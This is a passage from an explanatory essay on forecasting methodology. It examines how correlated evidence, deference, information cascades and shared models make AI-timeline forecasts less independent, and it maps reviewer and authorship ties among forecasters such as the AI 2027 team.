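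The shared starting point can matter more than the final forecasts. In one row of Dietrich's table of results for two people, both end at 75 percent. If they began at 25 percent, their combined probability is 96 percent. If they began at 75 percent, neither has found relevant evidence, and the combined probability stays at 75 percent. If they began at 90 percent, both have found evidence against the claim, and the combined probability falls to 50 percent. A reader who is told only that two experts both say 75 percent can't tell which starting point applies.

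With this method, nobody needs to explain their evidence, which may be confidential or too complicated to pass on. But the private evidence must be conditionally independent, and the method provides no check on how each person interprets it. If two members of a group of three have read a report that the third hasn't seen, the formula treats the report as private evidence and counts it twice. Dietrich offers a longer procedure for such cases, which builds up the combined probability in stages. Applying either method to AI outlooks takes guesswork, since forecasters normally publish a final number without the one they would have given on public evidence alone.

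Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, compare three ways to combine probabilities. Suppose one forecaster says 10 percent and another says 60. Linear pooling takes the ordinary average, 35 percent. Geometric pooling, which for a yes-or-no question means taking the geometric mean of the odds, gives 29 percent. Multiplicative pooling multiplies the evidence, as in the formula above, and gives 40 percent if both forecasters started at 20. Dietrich and List argue that linear pooling can be a fair compromise between people but has no good justification as a way of finding the truth. Geometric pooling suits people who have the same information, while multiplicative pooling suits people with private information.

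They also question the seemingly obvious rule that a group whose members all give the same probability should adopt it. If the two forecasters at 43 percent have separate evidence, they should settle on a higher number, because each raised their estimate for a reason the other hasn't heard.

People who run forecasting projects often average the forecasts and then "extremize" the result, pushing it closer to 0 or 100 percent. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) explains why this helps. An average is under-confident because each forecaster lacks some of what the others know, and the less their information overlaps, the more extremizing the average needs. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) applies the same reasoning to teams of superforecasters, whose averages often need little or no adjustment because the members know a great deal and have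 already shared most of it with one another.

AI forecasters who read the same benchmarks and one another's posts are more like one of these teams than a crowd of strangers, so their agreement gives a reader little reason to be more confident than their average. Extremizing can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. Squaring the odds, a simple way to extremize, moves every probability away from 50 percent, so it lowers 43 percent to 36, even though both forecasters in the example had raised their estimates from 20. For a claim that started out unlikely, an adjustment has to move the estimate away from its starting point, which requires knowing what that starting point was.

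### Whether followers add evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how someone outside a field should decide between experts who disagree, and whether it makes sense to count heads. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as accurate as the guru, so anyone who gives each accurate person a vote will be swayed by the size of the following. Goldman shows that this is a mistake. When a follower agrees with the guru, the likelihood ratio for the guru's claim changes by the factor

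chance that the follower agrees if the guru is right ÷ chance that the follower agrees if the guru is wrong

A blind follower agrees for certain either way, so the factor is 1 and the extra believer adds nothing.

A follower who accepts 80 percent of the guru's claims, or only 40 percent, still adds no evidence if the rate is the same for true and false claims. Barnett gives the example of a student who rolls a die during an exam, copies a neighbor's answer on anything but a six, and writes the opposite on a six. The student is fairly reliable and sometimes disagrees with the neighbor, but anyone who has already seen the neighbor's answer learns only whether the die came up six. Similarly, if a forecaster took a famous colleague's median and added two years out of general caution, the new date would differ from the colleague's but carry no new evidence about AI.

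A follower's agreement adds evidence if the factor is above 1. Suppose someone would accept 90 percent of a leader's true claims but only 60 percent of the false ones. The factor is 90/60, or 1.5, and this follower's agreement should raise a reader's probability from 43 percent to 53 percent. According to Goldman, this can happen if the follower reached the conclusion by a separate route, or if the follower listened to the leader's reasons, looked for objections the leader had missed, and found that none worked.

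In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2006) argues that the principle behind the guru example is not true in general, and he gives a qualified defense of going by the numbers. Alves and Posselt explain his argument in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* with the example of a weather forecaster. Sensible people who follow the forecaster may know nothing about weather and still be good judges of weather forecasters. Their trust is then evidence that this forecaster is worth listening to.

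An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a reader thinks a stranger is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 90 percent of the time, or a charlatan, who is right half the time. If the stranger predicts a fast takeoff, the reader should raise their estimate of its probability from 20 to 37 percent. The reader then learns that the stranger has a follower who is four times as likely to choose an expert as a charlatan. The stranger is now 80 percent likely to be an expert, and the probability of a fast takeoff rises to 53 percent, even though the follower knows nothing about AI.

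This is a gap in the guru example, but it fits Goldman's arithmetic. A good judge of experts is more likely to follow a leader who is right than one who is wrong, so the factor is above 1. The effect shrinks when readers can judge the leader for themselves. Anyone can check Kokotajlo's early forecasts, so one more admirer reveals little about how good they were.

Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, went further in 2013. According to Barnett, Lackey distinguishes followers who merely repeat a source from autonomous followers, who consider whether the source is reliable, watch for signs of error and compare the claim with what else they know. Lackey argues that autonomous followers add support even when their belief depends completely on the source. In Lackey's view, those who merely repeat the source add none because they form beliefs irrationally, not because they depend on it.

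An autonomous follower's agreement can raise the chance that an answer is correct by more than half as much as an independent colleague's would. Suppose Beth gets five exam questions in six right. If Chad copies her blindly, an answer they share has an 83 percent chance of being correct, the same as Beth's answer alone. If he checks each answer before copying it, catches half of her mistakes and never changes a correct answer, the chance is 91 percent. If he is as good as Beth and works separately, it is 96 percent.

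Barnett accepts that Chad's checking counts but argues that we still need the idea of dependence. In one of his examples, millions of people tell the sex of a chicken by how it struts, and one person tells by how it moves its head. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions call a chicken male and the one person calls it female, an onlooker should think the two equally likely. Nobody is irrational here, so Lackey's explanation doesn't apply. The millions also need not have copied one another, since each might have discovered the method alone.

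Barnett concludes that the test is whether an observer could have predicted the agreement in advance. If the second person was certain to agree with the first, their two opinions count as one, whatever the cause. By the same test, if Beth convinces Chad with an argument, his agreement is good evidence only to the extent that a bad argument from her would have failed. It is weaker evidence if Beth is charismatic enough to have convinced him with a bad one.

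In practice, then, these philosophers disagree less than they seem to. All of them would give weight to a follower who would have noticed a mistake, but not to one who would have repeated the claim either way. It is hard to tell which kind of follower someone is, and followers may not know themselves. A commenter on the 2022 forum post warned that a person who hears technical reasons for a short timeline may feel persuaded by them while really deferring to the speaker.

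### Agreement between people with different assumptions

People who reason from different assumptions usually make different mistakes. If one forecaster extrapolates benchmark scores and another studies how companies adopt software, a flawed benchmark will mislead only the first. They are less likely to agree on a false claim than two forecasters who share assumptions, so their agreement is stronger evidence that the claim is true.

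Agreement can be even stronger evidence when people's errors are negatively correlated than when they are independent. Barnett imagines two students who each answer five questions in six correctly but never get the same question wrong. They are both right on two-thirds of the questions and disagree on the rest, so whenever they agree, they are right. Their errors have a correlation of −0.2, and by the formula for the effective number, the two count as 2.5 independent people. Barnett concedes that such a perfect case is unrealistic but expects milder versions to occur, for instance when two people have complementary skills.

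The rival teams of April 2025 may be a mild version of this. Kokotajlo's team seems more likely to err by expecting AI too early, and Narayanan and Kapoor by expecting it too late. When they all endorsed the statement that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, most of the evidence came from Kokotajlo's team, because the statement went against its leaning. Narayanan and Kapoor would have endorsed it under almost any circumstances. With a 98 percent chance of endorsing it if it was true and a 95 percent chance if it was false, their agreement would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.03. If the chances for Kokotajlo's team were 80 and 40 percent, its agreement would have a ratio of 2.

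Agreement between people with different assumptions is stronger evidence only if those assumptions matter to the claim. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo's team disagree about whether China could outbuild the United States in computing power, but that doesn't make their predictions of a fast takeoff more independent. The takeoff models by Davidson and the AI Futures Project also differ in many details, but they all assume that software progress follows a fixed formula. If it doesn't, they are all wrong.

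A forecaster who differs from the others must also be competent for their agreement to count as evidence. A coin flip is conditionally independent of every forecaster, but its agreement is not evidence. An economist who has never looked closely at AI may bring fresh assumptions, but that helps only if the economist's forecasts are more likely to come out one way when the claim is true than when it is false. Choosing an uninformed outsider over an informed insider can therefore mean giving up some accuracy to gain some independence, and the trade may not be worth making.

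Agreement between opponents is also weaker evidence if they could agree only on a vague statement. Almost everyone who writes about AI could accept that it "may transform the economy", because few outcomes would prove that false. A statement that two rival camps draft together is especially likely to be vague, since each camp will try to remove whatever it can't accept. The statement about 2029 is better than most because it includes a date and a definition.

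Finally, opponents may agree for conflicting reasons. Kokotajlo's team thought strong AGI simply needed more time, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that any laboratory could build it. The statement about 2029 is probably true if either reason is correct. But the agreement isn't evidence for either reason, and it doesn't help predict the situation in 2032, by which time one camp expected strong AGI to be close and the other did not.

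## How one forecaster's view changes another's

Forecasters' errors are correlated partly because forecasters read one another. A colleague's forecast can be a good reason to change one's mind, since the colleague may know something one doesn't. But even people who follow others sensibly can leave later forecasters worse informed, and people also follow others for reasons that have little to do with evidence.

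### Information cascades

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how rational people can all settle on a wrong answer that they would have avoided by pooling what they knew. In an informational cascade, each person does best by following earlier choices and ignoring their own evidence. Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year.

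In a simple example, people say one after another whether a fast takeoff is coming. At the start, yes and no are equally likely to be correct. Each person has a private piece of evidence that points to the right answer 70 percent of the time, and hears the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them.

The first person answers based on their own evidence. If the second person's evidence supports that answer, they give the same one. If it doesn't, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second person tosses a coin.

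Suppose the first two people said yes and the third has evidence for no. The first yes must reflect evidence for yes, and the second probably does too, though it may have been a coin toss. Together, the two answers justify a 75 percent probability of yes. The third person's own evidence lowers that to 57 percent, still above half, so they say yes too. They would have said yes whatever their evidence was, so the fourth person learns nothing from their answer and faces the same choice, as does everyone after that.

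| First two answers | Chance | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 59.5% | Everyone else gives the right answer |
| One right, one wrong | 21% | The third person is in the first person's position |
| Both wrong | 19.5% | Everyone else gives the wrong answer |

A split only restarts the process, so the chance that the cascade ends up wrong is 19.5 ÷ (59.5 + 19.5), or about 25 percent. Someone who ignored the others would be wrong 30 percent of the time, so hearing a thousand earlier answers barely helps. If 25 people shared their evidence and went with the majority of it, they would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time. An outsider who hears a thousand people in a row say yes should be 75 percent confident that yes is right, the same as after hearing the first two.

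The order in which people speak affects how often a group is wrong. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where everyone knows that the first speaker is slightly better informed. If that person's evidence is right 71 percent of the time, the second person always follows, and so does everyone else. The group is then wrong 29 percent of the time instead of 25, because it uses only one person's evidence. According to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which reduced this problem. It also helps if the second person is stubborn. If they always trust their own evidence, and the others know this, the chance of a wrong cascade falls to 19 percent.

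Cascades are also fragile. One new public report can end a cascade of any length, even if the report is no more reliable than a single person's private evidence, because all the answers in the cascade rest on very little evidence.

### Why AI forecasts only partly fit the model

AI forecasters usually publish probabilities or dates, which reveal more than a yes or no. In the example, the first person could say 70 percent. The second would then say 84 percent if their evidence agreed and 50 percent if it didn't, and the third could work out what both had seen. As Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their review, cascades don't form if people's answers always depend at least a little on their own evidence.

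Rounding can stop people from learning from one another's forecasts. Suppose each person's evidence is right only 51 percent of the time, and people must choose from 49 evenly spaced probabilities, about two points apart. The first person believes 51 percent or 49 percent, depending on their evidence, but says 50 percent either way because it is the nearest option. The next person learns nothing from that answer, so they say 50 percent too. An AI forecaster who rounds a median to the nearest five years may similarly hide small pieces of evidence that would have been useful in combination.

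Forecasters also publish their reasons and revise their forecasts many times, whereas the people in the model each answer once. New AI systems keep supplying public evidence that could break a cascade. The model better fits yes-or-no decisions related to forecasting, such as whether to sign an open letter or fund work on a risk. Someone who sees hundreds of signatures can't tell what each signer knew or how many signed because of the names already there.

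### Hearing the same opinion several times

A forecaster can also give other people's opinions too much weight by losing track of where they came from. Suppose Ana and Ben both give a fast takeoff a 20 percent chance. Ana finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 and moves to 43 percent. Ben has no new evidence but trusts Ana, so he moves to 43 percent too. If Ana then treats Ben's change of mind as independent evidence of the same strength, she moves to 69 percent, although the two still have only one piece of evidence between them.

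People who follow AI forecasting can easily count the same forecast more than once. They may hear a researcher's timeline on a podcast, read it in a newsletter that quotes the podcast, and then hear it from a friend who subscribes to the newsletter. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call the failure to allow for such repetition "persuasion bias". In their model, people repeatedly average the estimates of those they listen to, as though each round contained new information. Someone's influence on the group then depends on how well connected they are as well as how much they know.

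*An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks* (Brandts, Giritligil and Weber, 2015) tested the model on students in Barcelona. Students in groups of four each got one clue to an unknown number, then exchanged estimates of it for 16 rounds along fixed one-way links. They could see a diagram of the links. In one network, Person 1's estimates reached all three others, while Person 2's reached only one. Since the clues were equally reliable, each should have counted for 25 percent of the final estimates.

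| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Weight predicted by the model | 38% | 7% | 19% | 36% |
| Weight observed | 36% | 7% | 22% | 34% |

Persons 3 and 4 had the same number of listeners, but Person 4 had much more influence because one of Person 4's listeners was Person 1, who passed the estimate on to everybody. Similarly, a forecaster whose only regular reader writes a popular newsletter could have more influence than one with a dozen readers who never publish. In a second network, where everyone sent and received the same number of estimates, the clues counted about equally.

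The evidence for the model is mixed. In an earlier experiment by Luca Corazzini and colleagues, which used a different lopsided network, people who listened to many others also gained influence, perhaps because the rest of the group assumed they knew more. Brandts and colleagues ran that network again with 19 new groups and got results closer to persuasion bias. No group in either of their experiments agreed completely by the last round.

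DeMarzo and colleagues also show that, in their model, if people exchange opinions on many subjects this way, their disagreements eventually line up along a single dimension, like left and right in politics. Someone's position on one issue then predicts their position on the others. This might help explain why short timelines, a fast takeoff and an arms race so often appear together in the outlooks. They would probably go together to some extent anyway, because the argument for a race depends partly on a fast takeoff.

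### Reputation

People in a cascade believe what they say, but forecasters who worry about their reputation may publish something other than what they believe. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a 1990 model by the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, in which a manager copies an earlier manager's decision to look more capable. Good judges tend to notice the same things, so a manager who is wrong alone looks incompetent, whereas a shared mistake may just look like bad luck.

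Competition can push a forecaster away from what others have predicted. Suppose nine forecasters have predicted that AGI will arrive in 2030, and a prize goes to whoever names the right year. A tenth forecaster gives 2030 a 25 percent chance and 2033 a 15 percent chance. Naming 2030 means sharing any prize ten ways, so it is worth 2.5 percent of the prize on average. Naming 2033, which nobody else has chosen, is worth 15 percent, so the forecaster does better by publishing the year they think is less likely.

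Scoring rules that reward honesty can fail once forecasters care about rank. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If an event has a 90 percent chance, someone who says 95 percent gets a slightly worse score on average than someone who says 90. But they beat the honest forecaster nine times out of ten, which may be enough to win a short tournament.

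The economists Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon reported in 2000 that stock analysts early in their careers were more likely than experienced analysts to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, and stayed closer to the consensus. Owen Lamont found that economic forecasters made more extreme predictions as they grew older and better established.

AI forecasters may feel similar pressures, though nobody has measured them well. A forecast of superintelligence can't be scored yet, so its author's reputation depends heavily on what colleagues think of the reasoning. This encourages forecasters to stay near their own group's view, which might be 2030 among safety researchers and much later in a university department. But forecasters can also gain public attention by departing from that view, because few journalists want to interview someone who repeats a common prediction. Published forecasts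 may therefore be more alike than forecasters' real beliefs in some groups and less alike in others.

### How a scenario frames other people's forecasts

A vivid scenario can shape the debate even among people who reject its dates. *AI 2027* described a series of milestones and a race between two countries, followed by a choice between slowing down and pressing on. Vitalik Buterin disputed its ending by asking what defenses the people in the story would have had. Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecasts on how society adopts AI, yet one of the main statements in their joint article with the *AI 2027* team was about when strong AGI would arrive. Newspapers reporting later timelines measured the change from the year in the scenario's title.

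The choice of question can affect a forecast as much as the evidence does, as it did in the 2023 survey, which asked about full automation in two ways. Critics did not necessarily accept the scenario's forecast, though, and some of the milestones are older than the scenario.

Details can also make a future seem more probable. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters at a conference about events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, which can't be right, because a suspension that follows an invasion is still a suspension. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension,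 which made it easier to imagine.

A scenario's omissions may matter more. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed several major causes, people hardly raised the probability of "all other problems", and experienced mechanics did little better. Forecasters who disagree about every date in a scenario would look independent, but they could likewise overlook almost all the same things because the scenario left them out.

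Common milestones do have a real benefit, because forecasts that share a definition are much easier to compare.

### Experiments on crowds

Experiments can show whether influence makes a crowd less accurate, because researchers can record what people thought before they saw anyone else's answer. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) recruited 144 students in Zurich for *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* and divided them into groups of 12. Each group answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police had recorded in 2006. The students answered every question five times and earned money for getting close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw nothing new on two questions, the group's average on another two, and everyone's answers on the last two.

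Seeing other answers made the students' estimates much more alike, but the groups' combined estimates did not become significantly more accurate. The students became more confident, even though the correct answer now lay toward the edge of each group's range, or outside it, rather than in the middle.

The title of the paper makes the result sound worse than it was. By a standard identity,

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates

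If the variance of the forecasts falls and the squared error of their average stays the same, the individual forecasts must have become more accurate on average. Suppose AGI arrives in 2030 and two forecasters had predicted 2028 and 2036. After talking, they move to 2031 and 2033. The average forecast is still 2032, so its squared error remains 4. The mean of their individual squared errors falls from 20 to 5. Both forecasters may be happy with the conversation, but an outsider who looks only at the range of their forecasts would now exclude 2030, which the earlier range included.

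*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports a larger experiment with a more encouraging result. Becker's 2018 dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, includes a version of the study and gives the details. The researchers recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the number of candies in a jar or the calories in a meal. Some worked alone, while the others joined networks of 40 and answered each question three times, seeing the average answer of their direct contacts before the second and third answers. Everyone had the same number of contacts in half of the networks, while one central member had far more than the rest in the other half.

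In the 13 networks without a central member, the spread of answers fell by 43 percent, about as Lorenz's team would have expected. But the error of the group's median also fell, by 12 percent, and the error of its mean by 10 percent. People whose first answers were more accurate tended to change them less, so the others moved toward them more than the reverse. In the networks with a central member, the group's estimates moved toward that person's answer. They improved if the central member's first answer was on the same side of the group's estimate as the truth, and got worse otherwise.

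Lorenz's groups had no dominant member either, so that can't explain why the two teams reached different conclusions. Becker argues that the earlier experiment was too small to detect the improvement. Lorenz and colleagues saw a slight fall in error, especially when students saw the average, and attributed it to the kind of question. Most students guessed too low and a few guessed far too high. For example, the first guesses about murders averaged 838, when the true number was 198. Students who moved toward such an average often moved closer to the truth. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) also questioned the 2011 result, because earlier research had found that this kind of feedback helped.

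Later work found that the effect of influence depends on a crowd's initial estimates. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), a mathematical modeling paper co-written by a member of Lorenz's team, concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether influence is good or bad in general. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Groups did better with similar influence among members when the first estimates were spread fairly evenly around the middle, but better with unequal influence when a few estimates were wildly high. Those wild guesses distort a plain average, but a randomly chosen influential member is unlikely to have made one.

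AI timelines also have a long tail of very late dates, so by this reasoning a prominent forecaster might sometimes improve the average. The advantage would probably be small, because people usually summarize timelines with a median, which a few extreme dates barely affect.

Applying Becker's result to AI also requires assuming that the forecasters who know most change their minds least. This was true on average when people estimated candies and calories. In a debate about takeoff, someone may refuse to move because they have better evidence, or because they have published a book defending their view. Becker also warns that the benefit may not extend to yes-or-no beliefs, where talking could make a mistaken majority larger. A group might therefore improve its estimate of when AI will automate research while more of its members come to the wrong answer about whether a fast takeoff will follow.

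### Language models as a common adviser

Forecasters who never speak to one another could still make more similar forecasts if they ask the same chatbot. Spiro (2026) found that the errors of three language models were strongly correlated, and also tested whether such errors had spread to people. The test used 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the site's combined forecast just before that month with the first one after February 1, 2023, to see whether it had moved toward the language models' answer.

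People's forecasts moved slightly toward the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But people and models can both move toward the truth without influencing each other. After Spiro accounted for movement toward the actual outcome, the forecasts had moved only about 2 percent of the remaining distance toward the models' answers, which could easily be chance. The plausible range was from 3 percent away from the models to 7 percent toward them. If the true effect was 2 percent, the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting it. Spiro estimates that a good test would need about 500 questions.

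Another test compared the subjects on which people and models tend to go wrong. Before ChatGPT, both overestimated the chance of technological events by about 25 percentage points, and their errors across five subjects had a correlation of 0.87. Afterward the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what one would expect if people were copying the models. The drop may be due to chance, since there were only five subjects and, in the later period, eight technology questions. The earlier similarity suggests that the models learned some of their mistakes from people, but it could be a coincidence.

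These Metaculus users had little reason to defer to the models, since their combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.084, against 0.161 for the best model. A more basic weakness of the test is that the models' answers came from GPT-4o and others of its generation, which nobody could have consulted in February 2023. The study therefore provides very little evidence about forecasters in 2026, who have much better models and use them for much more, including drafting whole reports, as Sarma and colleagues did.

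## Known ties among AI forecasters

Most AI forecasters thank their reviewers and name their sources, so there is a fairly good record of whom they talk to. A comment on someone's draft proves that the two people had contact, so one could have influenced the other. Two forecasters who use the same dataset or definition have a shared input. The record shows influence itself only when someone changes their mind and explains why.

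### The people behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has five authors but follows only Kokotajlo's timeline. On the AXRP podcast, Lifland recalled writing most of the first draft in early 2024. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on the chip and security forecasts.

Scott Alexander, who volunteered from October 2024, rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more engaging. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he took no credit for the forecast and described "trying to absorb their worldview" deeply enough to do it justice. He still expected the intelligence explosion later than Kokotajlo did. The scenario presents Kokotajlo's date, though readers who trust Alexander may take his name on it as a second opinion about the date.

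Hundreds of people read drafts, and the team thanks about 80 of them by name on AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. They include the forecasters Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has covered the team's later revisions. The list also includes Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic about how far current AI methods can go. The people listed read a draft and commented on it, but they may not have agreed with it, and the team may not have taken their advice.

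More than a dozen role-playing exercises also informed the scenario, and the team has run over 30. Each takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The game begins in April 2027, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it, so it can't test either of those predictions, only what people think would follow. Most games end in superintelligence and all involve cyberattacks, but whether the AI obeys people varies. The team found the exercises useful for its own thinking and reports that many players did too, so the team and the players probably influenced one another. Measuring how much would require players' forecasts from before and after a game.

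The team describes the forecasts it got from the company FutureSearch as independent. Four forecasters there made their own estimates of timelines, takeoff and revenue, and they expected a slower step from coding to research than Kokotajlo and Lifland did. But one of the four, Tolga Bilge, also reviewed the scenario, and a misleading benchmark could have skewed both groups' forecasts.

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both used to work at OpenAI, and Larsen did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for decades. A shared employer is weak evidence of influence, since former colleagues may agree because they saw the same things at work. Jonas Vollmer, who runs the team's operations, also helps manage Macroscopic Ventures, an investment fund and foundation that invested early in Anthropic. The fund gains if AI companies do well,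 but Vollmer didn't write the forecasts. The team invites donations on the same page without naming its donors.

### The European scenarios

*Advanced AI*, written for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), had several ties to *AI 2027*. Its team says it got informal feedback from the *AI 2027* team. Its members also met regularly with researchers from other organizations in the AI Scenarios Network, a study group where people criticize one another's scenarios. Daan Juijn, one of its authors, is listed as a reviewer of *AI 2027*.

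These contacts could explain why the two stories share small details, such as a special zone for Chinese researchers. CFG stopped adding material in April 2025, the month *AI 2027* came out, so the details may well have come from a draft or a conversation rather than the published version.

The European authors also credit *What 2026 looks like*, the scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, with early cues about what to track, including the supply of computing power and competition between organizations. He thus influenced which questions they asked, though not necessarily how they answered them. They found other examples to follow well outside this circle, including Shell's energy scenarios and the pathways that climate scientists use. For facts about AI, they relied on data from the research group Epoch AI and on the *International AI Safety Report*, whose lead author is Bengio.

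CFG's account doesn't show that any of its authors came to consider a fast takeoff more likely because of *AI 2027*. But they put no likelihoods on their scenarios, so such a change wouldn't be visible there.

### Definitions and models passed on

Greenblatt (2024), in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, defined "top-human-expert-dominating AI" as AI that beats the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task, works at least twice as fast and costs no more than five times as much. Cotra and Lifland commented on the draft. Kokotajlo's team then adopted the milestone, as Sarma and colleagues note in their RAND report, though the team's short definition leaves out the conditions on speed and cost. Greenblatt, in turn, later regretted leaving out the superhuman AI researcher, a level from the team's *AI 2027*.

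Two forecasters can use the same definition and still predict different dates, but the definition is a shared input to both forecasts. Greenblatt pointed out that AI might fully automate AI research while remaining worse than people at something like vision. Everyone forecasting the expert-dominating milestone would then be forecasting an event that comes after the one that matters, the full automation of AI research.

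In 2020, Cotra wrote a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) that estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain and when that much would be available. Its median estimate for the date was about 2050. Open Philanthropy also published Davidson's takeoff model. According to AI Futures Project, Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE model estimate the computing power needed for AGI in the same way as Cotra's report. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a simpler brain comparison in 1988.

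The AI Futures Project's own model omits the brain comparison but still uses Cotra's idea of "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.

Forecasters using this common method have reached different dates. Moravec first predicted human-level AI by 2010 and later changed that to 2040. With their original or median settings, Davidson's model gave 2040 and GATE gave 2034. The models all assume that enough effective compute will produce AGI, so they would all be wrong if it didn't. Sarma and colleagues say nobody has demonstrated that it will.

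The clearest recorded change of belief also involves a model. In December 2025, Kokotajlo noticed that the new AI Futures Model gave later dates than his intuition did. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and moved his timeline later. He had helped build the model and ran it with his own settings, so he wasn't simply adopting a colleague's answer. But his and Lifland's forecasts now used the same equations, so a mistake in them would affect both.

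A few ties reach beyond the two scenario teams. For example, Steve Newman, who reviewed *AI 2027*, helped organize or write *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on a July 2025 workshop there. The report describes both the view that AI will soon automate its own development and the view that it is only an extension of existing software tools.

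| Person | Own work | Also gave feedback on |
|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra | The 2020 brain-based model | *AI 2027*, Greenblatt's definitions, the RAND report |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Model | The RAND report |
| Eli Lifland | *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Model | Greenblatt's definitions |
| Ryan Greenblatt | The expert-dominating milestone | *AI 2027* |
| Daan Juijn | The European scenarios | *AI 2027* |
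| Yoshua Bengio | *International AI Safety Report* | *AI 2027* |
| Steve Newman | The CSET workshop | *AI 2027* |
| Arvind Narayanan | *AI as Normal Technology* | The RAND report |

The right-hand column lists contact between forecasters, which doesn't necessarily lead to similar forecasts. Narayanan and Kokotajlo, for example, commented on the same report and still expect very different futures.

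### Whom people defer to

Sam Clarke wrote *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, the October 2022 post about timelines that may all come from the same ten or so people. Clarke worried that the forecasters' audience readily gave timelines when asked but seldom explained how they had arrived at them, so groups of friends might converge for no good reason. Clarke asked people to say who they were deferring to, not just give a year. Clarke thought some convergence within a group was harmless or even useful, because it helps if different groups plan seriously for different dates.

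In 2018, over a dozen people told one commenter that AI would soon reach a certain threshold, which they believed because smart people they trusted had said so. A couple of them traced the prediction back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. It came true about a year later, so deferring to Hassabis worked out well, but the dozen people repeating his prediction added little or no evidence for it.

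Kokotajlo suggested the survey that went with the post. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports the answers of 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a related forum. Each respondent could name the three sources they deferred to most.

Respondents most often named themselves, meaning their own independent view, and Cotra, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky followed, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below them. Clarke and McCaffary also scored the answers, giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. This changed the order a little, but the same people ranked highest.

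The five people whom respondents trusted most fell into about three groups. Clarke and McCaffary put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one "Open Philanthropy cluster" because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Yudkowsky in a MIRI cluster and Kokotajlo in one of his own.

Anyone who saw the survey could answer it, so the 91 respondents may not represent even the forums' users. People who were proud of having their own view may have been keener to respond. A commenter suggested that the results showed only whom people claim to defer to, since it is uncomfortable to admit having no view of one's own. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much thought makes a borrowed view independent. Someone who named a less famous forecaster might have been getting Cotra's opinion secondhand.

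The survey also predates ChatGPT and *AI 2027*, so the ranking could be quite different today. The survey's results support a weak version of Clarke's warning, that people who relied on others relied mostly on a few, but can't confirm the stronger version, that nearly everything they knew came from ten people.

By 2026, the discussion had turned to when it makes sense to defer to forecasters. One proposal was to use a broad blend of experts' probabilities instead of choosing one forecaster. Well-informed people disagree about timelines, so adopting one expert's date means betting that the others are wrong, and a blend is safer. This is good advice for someone who can't judge the arguments, but the blend keeps any mistakes the experts share, so it may still be too narrow.

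Another writer half-jokingly considered assigning a forecaster to each side of a die and planning a career around whoever came up. The writer decided against it, partly because people who borrow a number without the reasoning can't tell how to change it when news arrives. Choosing whom to trust also takes judgment, since superforecasters have better track records but company leaders have inside information. One forecaster's partial remedy is to publish probabilities close to what they believed before considering other people's views. Even this forecaster found it hard to separate those earlier beliefs from other people's views after so many conversations.

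### Whether surveys, markets and models are independent

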